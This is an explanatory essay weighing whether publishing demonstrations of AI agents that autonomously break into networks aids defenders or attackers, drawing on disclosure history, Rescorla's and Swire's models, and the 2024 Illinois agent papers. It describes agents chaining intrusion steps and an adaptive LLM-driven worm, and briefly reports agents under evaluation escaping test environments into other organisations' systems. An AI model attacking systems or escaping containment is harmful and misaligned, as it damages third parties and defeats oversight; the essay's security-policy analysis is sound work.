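# Publishing Demonstrations of AI Agents That Break Into Networks: Proactive Security Research or Publicity for Known Threats?

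## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Since 2024, researchers have built AI agents that break into computer networks without human help, and have published the results. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions on a computer and carries them out with software tools. A demonstration is a published experiment in which a system attacks a test target to show that it can. Security researchers disagree about the value of these demonstrations. Some say defenders must see an attack before criminals use it. Others say certain attacks were already plainly possible, so demonstrating them teaches defenders nothing and may help attackers. In June 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from the University of Toronto, raised the question most sharply by describing a worm (a program that copies itself from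 machine to machine) that uses a language model to work out a new attack for each computer it targets.

Work like this is dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and harm, and so are most of the skills behind it. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems and report what they find, use much the same techniques as thieves. To judge a particular demonstration, readers need to know what the system did without human help and exactly what its authors published, and understanding both requires some technical terms.

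### The stages of an intrusion

Breaking into a network usually involves a series of smaller break-ins. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on defending computers, divides an attack into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and "affect". A slightly finer division makes it easier to follow what agents do.

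The intruder starts by finding out which computers are on the network and what software they run. Much of this is easy to learn, because software left on its default settings tends to identify itself to anyone who connects.

Then the intruder needs a weakness. It may be a mistake in the software, a feature that works as intended but can be abused, or a human slip such as leaving a default password unchanged. A known vulnerability is a publicly described security flaw, whether or not every machine has the patch. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, for which no patch exists. The difference matters to the dispute because demonstrating an attack through a zero-day gives the maker new information. When the attack uses known vulnerabilities, patches are already available, and if anything is new, it is what got through and how cheaply.

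Gaining access means using the weakness to make a machine run the intruder's commands. This first position, called a foothold, often gives the intruder only an ordinary user's privileges. The intruder then tries to raise those privileges to an administrator's by exploiting a second flaw or a careless setting. An administrator can read other people's files and switch off protective software.

The last step is lateral movement, in which the intruder goes from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The intruder can often do this by posing as the owner of a captured account and using that person's legitimate access rights. The intruder then repeats much of the sequence on the next machine, with better information than before.

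Intrusions have taken a lot of expert time because this chain is long. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says real attacks string together dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks. To break into a network, a program has to complete the whole chain, so doing one step very well is not enough.

### Agent, model and harness

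Security tools have automated single steps for decades. A vulnerability scanner checks machines against a list of known flaws and produces much the same results each time it runs. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks chosen by its author and spreads only where they work. Guan and colleagues point out that patching the flaws those attacks exploit has therefore been enough, so far, to interrupt such a worm.

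Instead of following the fixed list, an agent decides what to do at each step. The model proposes an action based on what has happened so far, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the output to propose the next action. If one approach fails, the agent can try another. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) compares building an agent to teaching students the methods of the trade, whereas a traditional exploit is code written against one concrete target. Agents are also less predictable, since the same agent may act differently on two runs against the same machine. The reasons a model gives for an action may be made up afterwards.

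Many people in the field were surprised that language models are good at penetration testing. In a 2021 survey, before ChatGPT, researchers concluded that AI was too immature to produce agents that could attack without human supervision. Happe and Cito (2025) argue in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* that models do well because much of the work is pattern-matching and company networks resemble one another. Industry studies suggest that over 90% of the Global Fortune 1000 rely on the same Microsoft product, Active Directory, to control who can log in to what. Much of what a tester learns on one such network applies to the next, and a model's training data describes a great many of them.

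The harness, which some authors call a "scaffold", is the ordinary software around the model. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Without it, the model can only produce text. How the work is divided between the two depends on the model. Large models have a lot of technical knowledge, while small ones know less, lose track of what they have discovered and repeat failed attempts. Guan and colleagues argue that small models still make good enough decisions to be dangerous, and that a good harness can supply much of the missing knowledge when the model needs it.

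A published harness becomes more capable as models improve, because anyone can run it with a newer model. Happe and colleagues cite one open-source harness, Cochise, whose success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that arrived from around November 2025. Researchers deciding whether to release a harness therefore can't test everything it will be able to do.

Who can turn the model off also matters. A company that serves a model over the internet can refuse requests and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, so the developer can do neither.

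Results from 2024 don't show what these systems can do now. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a weakly defended company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In September Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, recorded a 100% success rate on simulated network attacks but no successes against fully hardened targets. On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken through Zero Energy in every completed run. Zero Energy is a hardened simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the models succeeded in 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 runs,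 and that the newer model took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The conditions favoured the attacker. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that neither people nor AI were responding to the intrusion, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use.

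### What a publication can reveal

A paper about an attack can reveal that the attack is possible, how well it works, how to carry it out, or the working code. Authors can stop at any of these levels, and people who argue over whether "the attack" should have been published often have different levels in mind.

Announcing that an attack is possible, even without explaining how to do it, has some value to an attacker, who learns that the effort would not be wasted. NCSC observed in 2016 that attack techniques which a few skilled groups had developed for themselves usually became widely available once others discovered their use, sometimes within days. This suggests that knowing an attack is possible helps others reproduce it, though people who discover an attack in use often obtain a sample to copy, which an announcement does not provide.

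Success rates, costs, time and conditions describe how well an attack works. The Zero Energy figures, 15 hours and $168 with nobody responding to alarms, are an example. They can help a security team decide how to spend its budget in a way that the general claim "AI can hack networks" cannot. A criminal choosing between projects can use the same figures, but they do not explain how to build the agent.

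The hardest decision is how much of the method to publish. The method covers how the harness breaks up the task, what information the model receives and which techniques the agent can use. Other researchers want these details to check the result and design defences that would catch such a system, but an attacker could use them to build one. The Toronto group published the outline and left out parts of the design, including the structure of the agent's reasoning and the tools it could call on.

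Working code lets someone run an attack without understanding it. Turning a described method into a working program used to be a barrier because it took skill and time, but it has become easier. Happe and colleagues describe non-experts instructing language models to write complex exploits and tools without the years of training that used to come first. An author who publishes the full method and withholds only the code is therefore withholding less than they would have been in 2023.

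Uplift is the usual term for what a publication lets someone do that they could not already do as easily. It depends on the reader as well as the paper, so code that adds nothing to the abilities of an intelligence service may help a novice a great deal. Uplift also shrinks as the alternatives improve. One of the first academic prototypes, from 2023, tried to raise its privileges on a single vulnerable Linux machine, and it probably offers little to anyone with access to a current model.

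### Doing the work and publishing it

Whether to run an experiment of this kind and how much of it to publish are separate questions, and a good answer to the first settles very little about the second. For example, "somebody has to find out" is a reason to run the test but not to post the code.

Running an experiment and publishing it also carry different risks. An unpublished experiment can still do damage. In 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. If an experiment is perfectly contained, any harm comes from publishing it. Even careful authors conflate the two. Guan and colleagues discuss the case for the research and the choice of redactions under separate headings, but the first discussion ends by weighing the benefits of "conducting and publishing" together, as if the same argument justified both.

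Computer security researchers have argued for decades about how to publish flaws and attacks, and two customs have emerged. Full disclosure means publishing a flaw or attack to everyone at once. Coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, means first telling those who can fix a flaw and publishing later. Coordinated disclosure suits a flaw in one product but, as Happe and colleagues argue, it suits an agent poorly, because an agent attacks whatever weaknesses it finds, so there is no single maker to warn and no patch to wait for. They add that particular flaws an agent finds must still be reported to the makers of the affected products. A third arrangement, structured access, lets vetted people use a model or tool under conditions instead of releasing it to everyone. The Toronto group is setting up a similar arrangement with its university for the worm's code.

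The argument for demonstrating and publishing such attacks is that defenders prepare for what they believe attackers can do, and those beliefs lag behind the facts. Earlier evaluations had concluded that models small enough to run on a single graphics processor were not a serious threat, so whether one could drive a worm was an open question until somebody tried. A criminal who tried first would not have published the results. Published evidence lets other people check the claim and start work on defences while there is still time.

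The case against publication starts with how little defenders may gain. If the demonstrated attack used known vulnerabilities, the advice is still to patch, restrict access and watch the network. Attackers, meanwhile, may be quicker to use what they read. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Happe and colleagues argue from the principle of doing no harm that a tool should stay unreleased if it lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it aids defence. They also note that researchers in this field have often reassured readers that their prototypes were too weak for criminals to bother with, which recent models have made less convincing.

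Events so far have not shown which position is right, and both sides can cite the same ones. In November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using agent software originally designed for red teaming, or authorised mock attacks. A critic can say that defensive work has become a weapon, much as predicted. But the agency also said that none of the weaknesses involved was new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The changes were in speed, scale, persistence and cost. A critic can take that as proof that there was never anything to demonstrate, while a supporter can reply that finding out how fast or cheap an attack has become requires running one.

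## How computer security argued over publishing attacks before language models

After the Morris worm spread across the internet in 1988, the US defence research agency DARPA had the CERT Coordination Center set up in Pittsburgh, which took reports of software flaws and dealt with the makers. Some researchers thought this arrangement was failing. In November 1993 one of them, Scott Chasin, started a mailing list called Bugtraq, whose policy was to publish flaws regardless of what the maker had done about them. It had 2,500 subscribers by May 1995.

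Bugtraq practised full disclosure, while CERT and most software makers preferred coordination. Supporters of full disclosure held that people running vulnerable machines should know as much as their attackers, and that makers would repair flaws sooner if customers knew about them. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier still argued in 2007 that public scrutiny is the only reliable way to improve security. Makers answered that repairs take time, and that until a repair exists, publishing a flaw mostly helps attackers.

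For individual flaws, practice drifted towards a compromise. Rescorla's 2004 workshop paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, remarked that advisories without a fix were no longer common, and that software makers often announced the flaw and the patch together. Attack tools did not fit this compromise because, as with agents, there is no single software maker to warn.

### SATAN and Metasploit

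SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, turned this into a public quarrel. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released it for free on 5 April 1995. A user gave it the name of a machine or of an organisation's whole network, and it checked each computer for common weaknesses without breaking in. It then listed the weaknesses it had found, with a tutorial on each one and how to fix it.

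*Quotes about SATAN*, a page in the program's own documentation, collects alarmed reactions from the press. The Oakland Tribune carried the line "It's like randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses", and the San Jose Mercury carried one about free rocket launchers. The New York Times raised a more specific worry, that the program found weaknesses nobody had a solution for. Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics after he told the company of his plan, though he described the parting as mutual.

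A month before the release, Farmer and Venema posted a notice, *What SATAN Is* (1995), arguing that every problem on SATAN's list was well known, that official advisories or handbooks had described them all, and that intruders had long exploited them. Intruders also had more capable tools, which Farmer and Venema had too but chose not to give away. They also staged the release. *Summary*, a post on a mailing list for managers of Sun computers, reproduces the schedule, under which selected experts would get the program in February, selected major sites in March along with public documentation, and everybody else in April.

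SATAN looked for flaws that were already known, but the claim that it held nothing new was less true of the program itself. *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (Brown, 1995) pointed out that the published information was hard to find and collate, and that in practice only dedicated network administrators knew where to look. SATAN collated it for anyone who could run the program. A similar scanner had been on the internet for several years, but according to *A Look at SATAN* (Fisher, 1995), its public version was weaker and had no user interface.

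Fisher, who worked for the US Department of Energy's incident response team, was calmer about SATAN than the newspapers were. He wrote that a system's safety would depend on who used SATAN on it first. Most of the weaknesses had fixes, but some did not yet have satisfactory ones, so the New York Times had a point. Two days after the release, his team announced Courtney, a program it had written to recognise a SATAN scan and report the machine it came from. Detection was fairly easy because SATAN left so many entries in the logs of the machines it scanned. Embarrassingly for a security tool, SATAN had a potential flaw of its own. On 21 April, CERT's *SATAN Vulnerability* (1995) warned that passwords could be disclosed on systems running version 1.0 or earlier, a problem that version 1.1 fixed.

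SATAN's release did not cause the predicted catastrophe, but it did not lead to a general clean-up either. In late 1996 Farmer used SATAN and some simple extra tests on about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks, newspapers and federal agencies, and on 500 others for comparison. Garfinkel (1996), in *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack*, reported that Farmer rated 31% of the sites highly vulnerable and another 34% somewhat vulnerable. Farmer (1996), in *Shall we dust Moscow?*, guessed that more intrusive methods would have found serious flaws in 70% to 80% of them. By then, SATAN, which found such flaws and explained how to repair them, had been free to download for 20 months. Farmer had no survey from before the release, so his figures don't show whether SATAN had made things better or worse. They do show that giving defenders information is not enough to make them act on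 it.

Metasploit, which the researcher HD Moore released in 2003, went further than SATAN, which only pointed to weaknesses. It supplied working code for exploiting them, in a common format, so users didn't have to write any. Supporters argued that a tester who can actually break in settles whether a flaw matters. Critics feared that it would also help unskilled people with bad intentions break in. Happe and colleagues grant that Metasploit opened exploits to many more users, but they note that its developers still chose which attacks it contained and a person still had to choose the target. Metasploit became standard equipment for penetration testers, which is good evidence of its value to defenders but doesn't show how many break-ins the same code made possible.

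### Does disclosure reduce break-ins?

Rescorla tried to replace the slogans with a calculation. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If she reports it, the maker publishes a patch and a description, and attackers go after everyone who has not yet installed the patch. Those break-ins have a cost, which we can call *public*. If she keeps quiet, there is some probability *p* that a criminal will find the same flaw. He will exploit it secretly for a while, at a further cost, *secret*, until somebody notices, and then the public phase will follow anyway. Reporting the flaw therefore lowers the expected cost of break-ins only if

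*p* × (*secret* + *public*) > *public*

For example, if attacks in the secret phase do a quarter as much damage as those in the public phase, *p* has to be above 80%. The result depends on how often criminals rediscover what researchers find.

Rescorla estimated *p*, the chance that a criminal would find the same flaw, from ICAT, a US government database of flaws. If researchers were depleting a program's supply of flaws, they should find fewer as the program aged, and a criminal would have a fair chance of finding any particular one. Two people would seldom find the same flaw if the supply was practically endless. Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline in discoveries only for the 1999 group. On the assumptions most favorable to disclosure, researchers would find half of a program's flaws in about two and a half years. The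 data were also consistent with no depletion, in which case *p* is close to zero and routine disclosure only adds break-ins.

Rescorla also showed that disclosure might not be worthwhile even if criminals eventually rediscovered every flaw, because people prefer a harm later to the same harm now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a criminal's discovery would have to cause about 12% more harm than a researcher's to justify immediate disclosure, and at 12% a year it would have to cause about 52% more. He doubted that criminals' secret use of a flaw did that much extra damage, since heavy use tends to reveal it.

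Rescorla's critics challenged his assumption that people find flaws in random order. On a cryptography mailing list in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon said that, in his long experience, the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested the claim about depletion on better data. They traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay unusual attention to security, and used the source code to work out when each had entered. Of these, 87, or 62%, had been there from the start of the study. They found strong statistical evidence that the rate at which people reported those old flaws fell, but it fell slowly, and the flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. In his doctoral dissertation, Ozment also reported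 strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently find the same flaws.

So the number of remaining flaws can shrink, at least in a carefully maintained system, and *p* is not zero. But Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how hard people were looking for flaws, so a falling rate of reports could partly reflect falling interest.

Supporters of disclosure have firmer numbers on how software makers behave. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from CERT and the security site SecurityFocus to measure how disclosure timing affected patch timing. Disclosure made a maker 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Makers of open-source software patched faster than makers of closed software, and severe flaws got patches sooner than minor ones. Makers were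 slower to patch flaws that CERT had not handled, perhaps because CERT had better contacts and its analysis was valuable. Publicity and coordination therefore both seem to have helped, a view that neither side in the 1990s was inclined to express.

Even when a patch comes out sooner, machines remain vulnerable until it is installed. Rescorla noted that large numbers of them stayed vulnerable for months after a flaw became public. He cites a 2000 study by Browne and colleagues, which found that break-ins stayed fairly low while only a description of a flaw was available and rose dramatically once someone had made a tool for exploiting it. That study predates Metasploit, and flaws that attract tool-writers may also be the ones that attackers would have favoured anyway. Even so, it is a reason not to treat publishing a paper about a flaw as equivalent to releasing a program that exploits it.

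These arguments don't settle the case of AI agents. Rescorla argued against routinely publishing new examples of known types of flaw, but he thought research into new classes of flaw, automatic methods of finding them and defences might well be worthwhile. An agent that attacks through known vulnerabilities is closer to those exceptions because it reveals a method. Other groups are also probably much more likely to rediscover that method than an obscure bug, since any number of them can buy access to the same models and try the same thing.

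### Who learns what from a publication

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) contrasts the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" with the programmers' rule that there is no security through obscurity, and asks when each is right. He answers that it depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. His example of disclosure that helps defenders a lot and attackers little is open-source software, while disclosing military secrets does the reverse. When disclosure helps both sides a lot, he calls it information sharing, and the problem is to reach friends without reaching enemies. When it helps neither side much, the information is already in the public domain.

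Swire explained much of the difference by how often an attacker can try. A hidden trench surprises the enemy once, but anyone can probe a firewall or a piece of mass-market software repeatedly and learn from each attempt, so hiding its design achieves little. Dave Aitel, a security researcher, objected that the comparison underrated how different computers are. Aitel (2004) wrote to Swire that you know if someone stole your chair today, but you may not know if someone hacked you. His point matters for any attempt to count the damage after a publication, because victims may never notice it.

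People who publish attack tools often appeal to the programmers' rule, but that rule is about defenders who hide the design of their own systems. The failure of that kind of secrecy is poor evidence about whether withholding an attack program works.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, considers only the harms of spreading information. He defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable reader can work out, and Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to try. An attention hazard arises even when the information is already public, because an adversary searching through countless ways to do harm benefits when experts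 point to the effective ones.

That last category weakens a common defence of publication, that the information was already public. Farmer and Venema made this argument for SATAN, but attackers may still gain when someone collates scattered facts or draws attention to them. Yet Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress a topic often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the hidden information is valuable. He catalogued risks without estimating how common or serious they were, so his categories cannot show that a given paper should stay unpublished.

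By 2019 AI researchers were borrowing from these arguments. OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, and called its staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure. Two master's students at Brown University promptly built and published their own version to show that holding it back was futile. One of them pointed out that security researchers often delayed publication by only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought both sides had drawn their conclusions from computer security, where flaws are unusually easy to fix. A software patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and can install itself over the internet.

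Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix than flaws in software. In 2003 a computer scientist published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths were furious, understandably, because the only complete remedy was to replace lock systems by hand all over the world. Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that much misuse of AI would exploit weaknesses that are similarly hard to fix. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, they exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would increase harm in a significant fraction of AI cases.

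Agents that break into networks fall somewhere between the software flaw and the master key. Many of the flaws they use have patches, but the agents also exploit reused passwords and careless settings, which thousands of organisations each have to correct separately.

Shevlane and Dafoe also asked which attackers gain from publication. The most skilled could have made the discovery themselves, and the least skilled cannot use it, so publication mainly helps those in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Which attackers fall in that zone depends on what is published. An original insight helps people who were almost good enough to have it themselves, whereas code helps less skilled people. For defenders, "sounding the alarm" helps a lot when the danger is one of many hidden ones, but doesn't help when it is the single obvious way to misuse a technology.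 Critics of AI attack demonstrations are making more or less the same argument six years later.

### A simple inequality

These arguments fit into one comparison. Publication helps when the harm averted by better-prepared defenders exceeds the harm added by attackers' uplift:

harm averted > harm added

A numerical estimate starts with the loss that a type of attack would cause over some period if nobody published anything. The harm averted depends on the share of that loss borne by organisations that would prepare only because of the publication, and on how much of their loss the preparation prevents. The harm added depends on how many extra attacks the publication makes possible. Because those attacks also face the better-prepared organisations, the added harm is calculated from the loss that remains after preparation.

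As an example with invented numbers, suppose the attack would cost its victims $100 million over two years. Organisations bearing 30% of that loss take the threat seriously only after reading the paper, and their preparations prevent half of their losses. That averts 30% × 50% × $100 million, or $15 million, and leaves $85 million. The paper also leads to 10% more attacks, which adds $8.5 million. Overall, publication reduces losses by $6.5 million. The table varies these assumptions, and its figures are also invented.

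| Situation | Loss borne by newly convinced defenders | Share of that loss prevented | Extra attacks | Harm averted | Harm added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 50% | 10% | $15.0m | $8.5m | $6.5m better |
| Attackers already know | 30% | 50% | 2% | $15.0m | $1.7m | $13.3m better |
| Defenders already believe | 5% | 50% | 10% | $2.5m | $9.75m | $7.25m worse |
| No quick fix exists | 30% | 10% | 10% | $3.0m | $9.7m | $6.7m worse |
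| Attackers know and defenders believe | 5% | 50% | 2% | $2.5m | $1.95m | $0.55m better |

The last row, Swire's public domain, complicates the charge that a demonstration is only publicity for a known threat. If everyone already knows about the attack, demonstrating it is nearly useless and nearly harmless. To show that the demonstration does damage, a critic has to argue that defenders already believed in the attack while some attackers still lacked the means to carry it out. An author who defends publication usually has to argue that criminals knew more about the attack than defenders did. Either can be true, but calling the attack obvious doesn't establish either one unless someone specifies who already knew about it.

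Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend applying the comparison to each part of a publication separately. Publishing working code may convince a few more sceptics than reporting a success rate, but it also leads to many more attacks if the finding by Browne and colleagues still holds. The comparison can therefore easily favour publishing a paper's results but withholding an appendix that contains the code.

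People often make the right-hand side small by saying that another group will publish the same thing next month. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every group can say it of every other. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. This seems right as a rule for a profession, but it is hard on the individual author, who may hold back and then watch a rival publish everything.

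Nobody has a reliable way to measure these quantities beforehand. The comparison is mainly useful for showing which one a person is assuming.

### Export controls on intrusion software

Authors have mostly made these judgements themselves. The best-known attempt to bring in the law was through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty countries to restrict exports of conventional weapons and dual-use goods and technologies. In 2013 its members added intrusion software to the list of controlled exports to limit cross-border sales of offensive tools.

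Security researchers objected because much of their ordinary work also crosses borders. Someone who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product has to describe it to that company, and the clearest description is often code that exploits it. Bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, accept reports from around the world. Happe and colleagues recount that the controls hindered both activities. A researcher might have needed an export licence to warn a maker about a flaw in its own software, and the delay would have helped attackers, who would not have waited for a licence. In terms of the inequality, the rule would have been at least as certain to reduce the harm averted as the harm added.

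From 2015 to 2017, researchers, bug-bounty platforms and major software makers protested together against the controls, though some of them had been on opposite sides of the disclosure dispute. The United States declined to implement the controls as originally written, and the members narrowed them to allow benign security work. The European Union kept intrusion software on its own list of controlled dual-use exports in a 2021 regulation, which has drawn the same criticism.

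## The 2024 Illinois papers, which withheld their code and prompts

In 2024 Daniel Kang's research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published three papers on agents that attack software without human help. The group described each agent in outline but withheld its code and prompt, the written instructions given to the model. Newer models have far surpassed the results, but the papers still matter to the argument over publication because critics complained that nobody could check them, and because enough time has passed to ask what the secrecy achieved.

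### Websites, known flaws and teams

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built test websites with 15 weaknesses, graded from easy to hard, and gave an agent ten minutes to reach a goal on each, such as stealing private user information. The agent did not know which weakness a site had, but it could consult six public documents on web hacking. The group tested ten models, giving each five attempts per weakness and counting one success as enough, since an attacker only has to get in once. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, succeeded on 11 of the 15. The older GPT-3.5 succeeded on one, and eight open-weight models on none. Much of GPT-4's success depended on the documents and the detailed prompt. Without them, its score fell from 73% to 13%.

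The group had made those weaknesses for the test. In a second paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, published in April, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) reproduced 15 flaws in real open-source software. A "one-day" is a known vulnerability that somebody has not yet patched. Fourteen of the flaws came from the CVE database, a public catalogue that gives each flaw a number and a short description. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws when the agent had the description, but only one when it did not. Without the description, it still identified the flaw in a third of the cases but could seldom exploit it. It also tended to keep trying variations of one type of attack.

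Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, tried to correct that habit by dividing the work among several agents. A planning agent explored the website and decided what to try. A manager chose among six specialists, each built for either one kind of attack or general use, and passed on what earlier attempts had found. None of the agents received a description of the flaw. The team exploited 42% of 14 flaws within five attempts, twice the rate of a single GPT-4 agent that also had no description. When the researchers removed the planning structure and picked specialists at random, the rate fell to a sixth.

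*AutoPentest* (2025), which describes another multi-agent system, points out that the title of that paper is misleading. All 14 flaws were publicly known. They were "zero-days" only in that they were published after the model's training data ended and nobody told the agents about them. The paper's original version gave different figures, a 53% success rate on 15 flaws.

| | Test websites (February) | Known flaws (April) | Teams of agents (June, revised figures) |
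|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 15 weaknesses on purpose-built sites | 15 flaws in real software | 14 flaws in real web software |
| Models | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, eight open-weight models | The same ten | GPT-4, two open-weight models |
| GPT-4 with a description, within five attempts | Not tested | 87% | About 1.8 times the team's rate, for a single agent |
| GPT-4 without a description, within five attempts | 73% | 7% | 42% |
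| GPT-4 on a single attempt | 43%, without a description | 40%, with one | 18%, without one |
| Other models | GPT-3.5 7%, the rest 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model cost per success | $9.81 | $8.80 | $24.40 |
| Group's estimate for a human expert | $80 | $25 | $75 |

The cost figures are rough, as the group acknowledged each time. The success rates also come from very small samples. The 15 known flaws were not a random selection, because the group could use only those it managed to reproduce. Even if they had been random, 13 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 62% and 96%. If all 14 flaws in the team experiment had been equally hard, an 18% chance of success on each attempt would have led to success on about 63% of them within five attempts. The actual figure was 42%, which means that the team kept succeeding on the same few flaws.

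### What the group disclosed, and to whom

The group ran its main experiments on sandboxed copies, cut off from real users. In the February paper, however, Fang and colleagues also tested their best agent on about 50 live websites, chosen because they looked old and neglected. The agent found a weakness on one site. The site held no personal information, so the group saw no concrete harm. The group looked for the site's creator afterwards, could not find any contact details and kept the site's identity secret. That owner, at least, cannot have agreed to the test, and the paper's assurance that sandboxing protected real systems does not cover the live tests.

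The group told OpenAI about its findings each time, and did so before publishing the first two papers. In February the group seems to have decided on its own to withhold the details. It judged that the downsides of a full release outweighed the benefits, and it offered the details to researchers on request. By April OpenAI had explicitly asked the group not to make the prompts public, and Fang and colleagues again offered them on request. In the third paper, Zhu and colleagues wrote that OpenAI wanted the agents kept confidential. They withheld both code and prompts and did not offer them to anyone.

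OpenAI said its request was meant to keep bad actors from replicating the experiment, according to Axios' *AI models inch closer to hacking on their own* (2024). Kang told Axios that the work technically broke GPT-4's terms of service and could get his team banned, although OpenAI had been responsive so far. *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* (Adams, 2024) reports that OpenAI publicly thanked the researchers. Still, OpenAI could have ended the research by closing an account, so it is hard to treat the group's compliance as an independent judgement about risk.

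Telling OpenAI was a kind of coordinated disclosure, and it made more sense in early 2024 than it would now. GPT-4 was the only model tested that could do much, so OpenAI alone could in principle have stopped these agents by refusing their requests, but there is little sign that it did. In February, Fang and colleagues noted that OpenAI's service did not block the attacks. The team experiment included flaws published in late May, so GPT-4 was still carrying out such attacks at least three months after OpenAI first heard of them, unless the company had made an exception for the researchers.

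### The objections

The security researcher Chris Rohlf responded to the first two papers within days of their attracting attention. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, Rohlf (2024) objected that the group had not compared its agent with existing tools. Ordinary programs had been finding and exploiting the same kinds of weakness for years by trying many inputs, so a 73% success rate meant little unless readers knew how those programs would have scored. He was also unimpressed that the agent had found only one weakness in 50 live sites, which were chosen because they seemed likely to be neglected.

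The April paper included two common scanners, and both scored zero. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the scanners could not test for several of the kinds of flaws involved.

Rohlf's second objection, that the agent could have found the exploits online, was more damaging. The agent could search the web, and Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, each linked from the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Most were a few lines long. Fang and colleagues had stressed that 11 of their 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that it still exploited nine of those. This rules out the possibility that GPT-4 had memorised those nine exploits, but the agent could still have looked them up. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, with no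 web access, it failed because it lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. He concluded that the agent was an intelligent scanner and crawler that joined existing pieces together. According to TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself*, whose headline again mislabels known flaws, GPT-4 did need information from the links in the description as well as the description itself.

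A log of the agent's actions would probably have shown whether it copied the exploits or devised its own, but the group released no logs, and Rohlf objected that nobody could verify any of this. In the April paper, Fang and colleagues had described the same difficulty with another team's agent. It seemed to perform much worse than theirs, but they could not easily tell why because that team had not released the agent's details.

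Shanchieh Yang, who directs research at the Rochester Institute of Technology's cybersecurity institute, told Gregory (2024) that the headline figure of 87% might be an overstatement. Some readers thought the result too obvious to need a paper. The Stack quoted a sarcastic post by Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security company Tenable: "No one could have possibly seen this coming". Schneier (2024) quoted the February abstract in a blog post, *AIs Hacking Websites*, where one commenter wrote that nobody had seriously demonstrated anything, and another that the paper contained nothing people didn't expect. Both complaints can be fair, since an expected result can still be badly supported.

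Even if Rohlf was right about the copying, an agent that finds a public exploit and makes it work could be dangerous. Koshy (2024), in the mailing-list reply *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, argued that what mattered was how quickly flaws were exploited compared with how quickly they were patched, and that the people doing the patching were losing. Defenders used to have some time. A 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, cited in a later Anthropic post on exploits for known flaws, found that 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. For the 11 Illinois flaws with public exploits, that wait was already over, so the agent could have saved an attacker labour but not much time.

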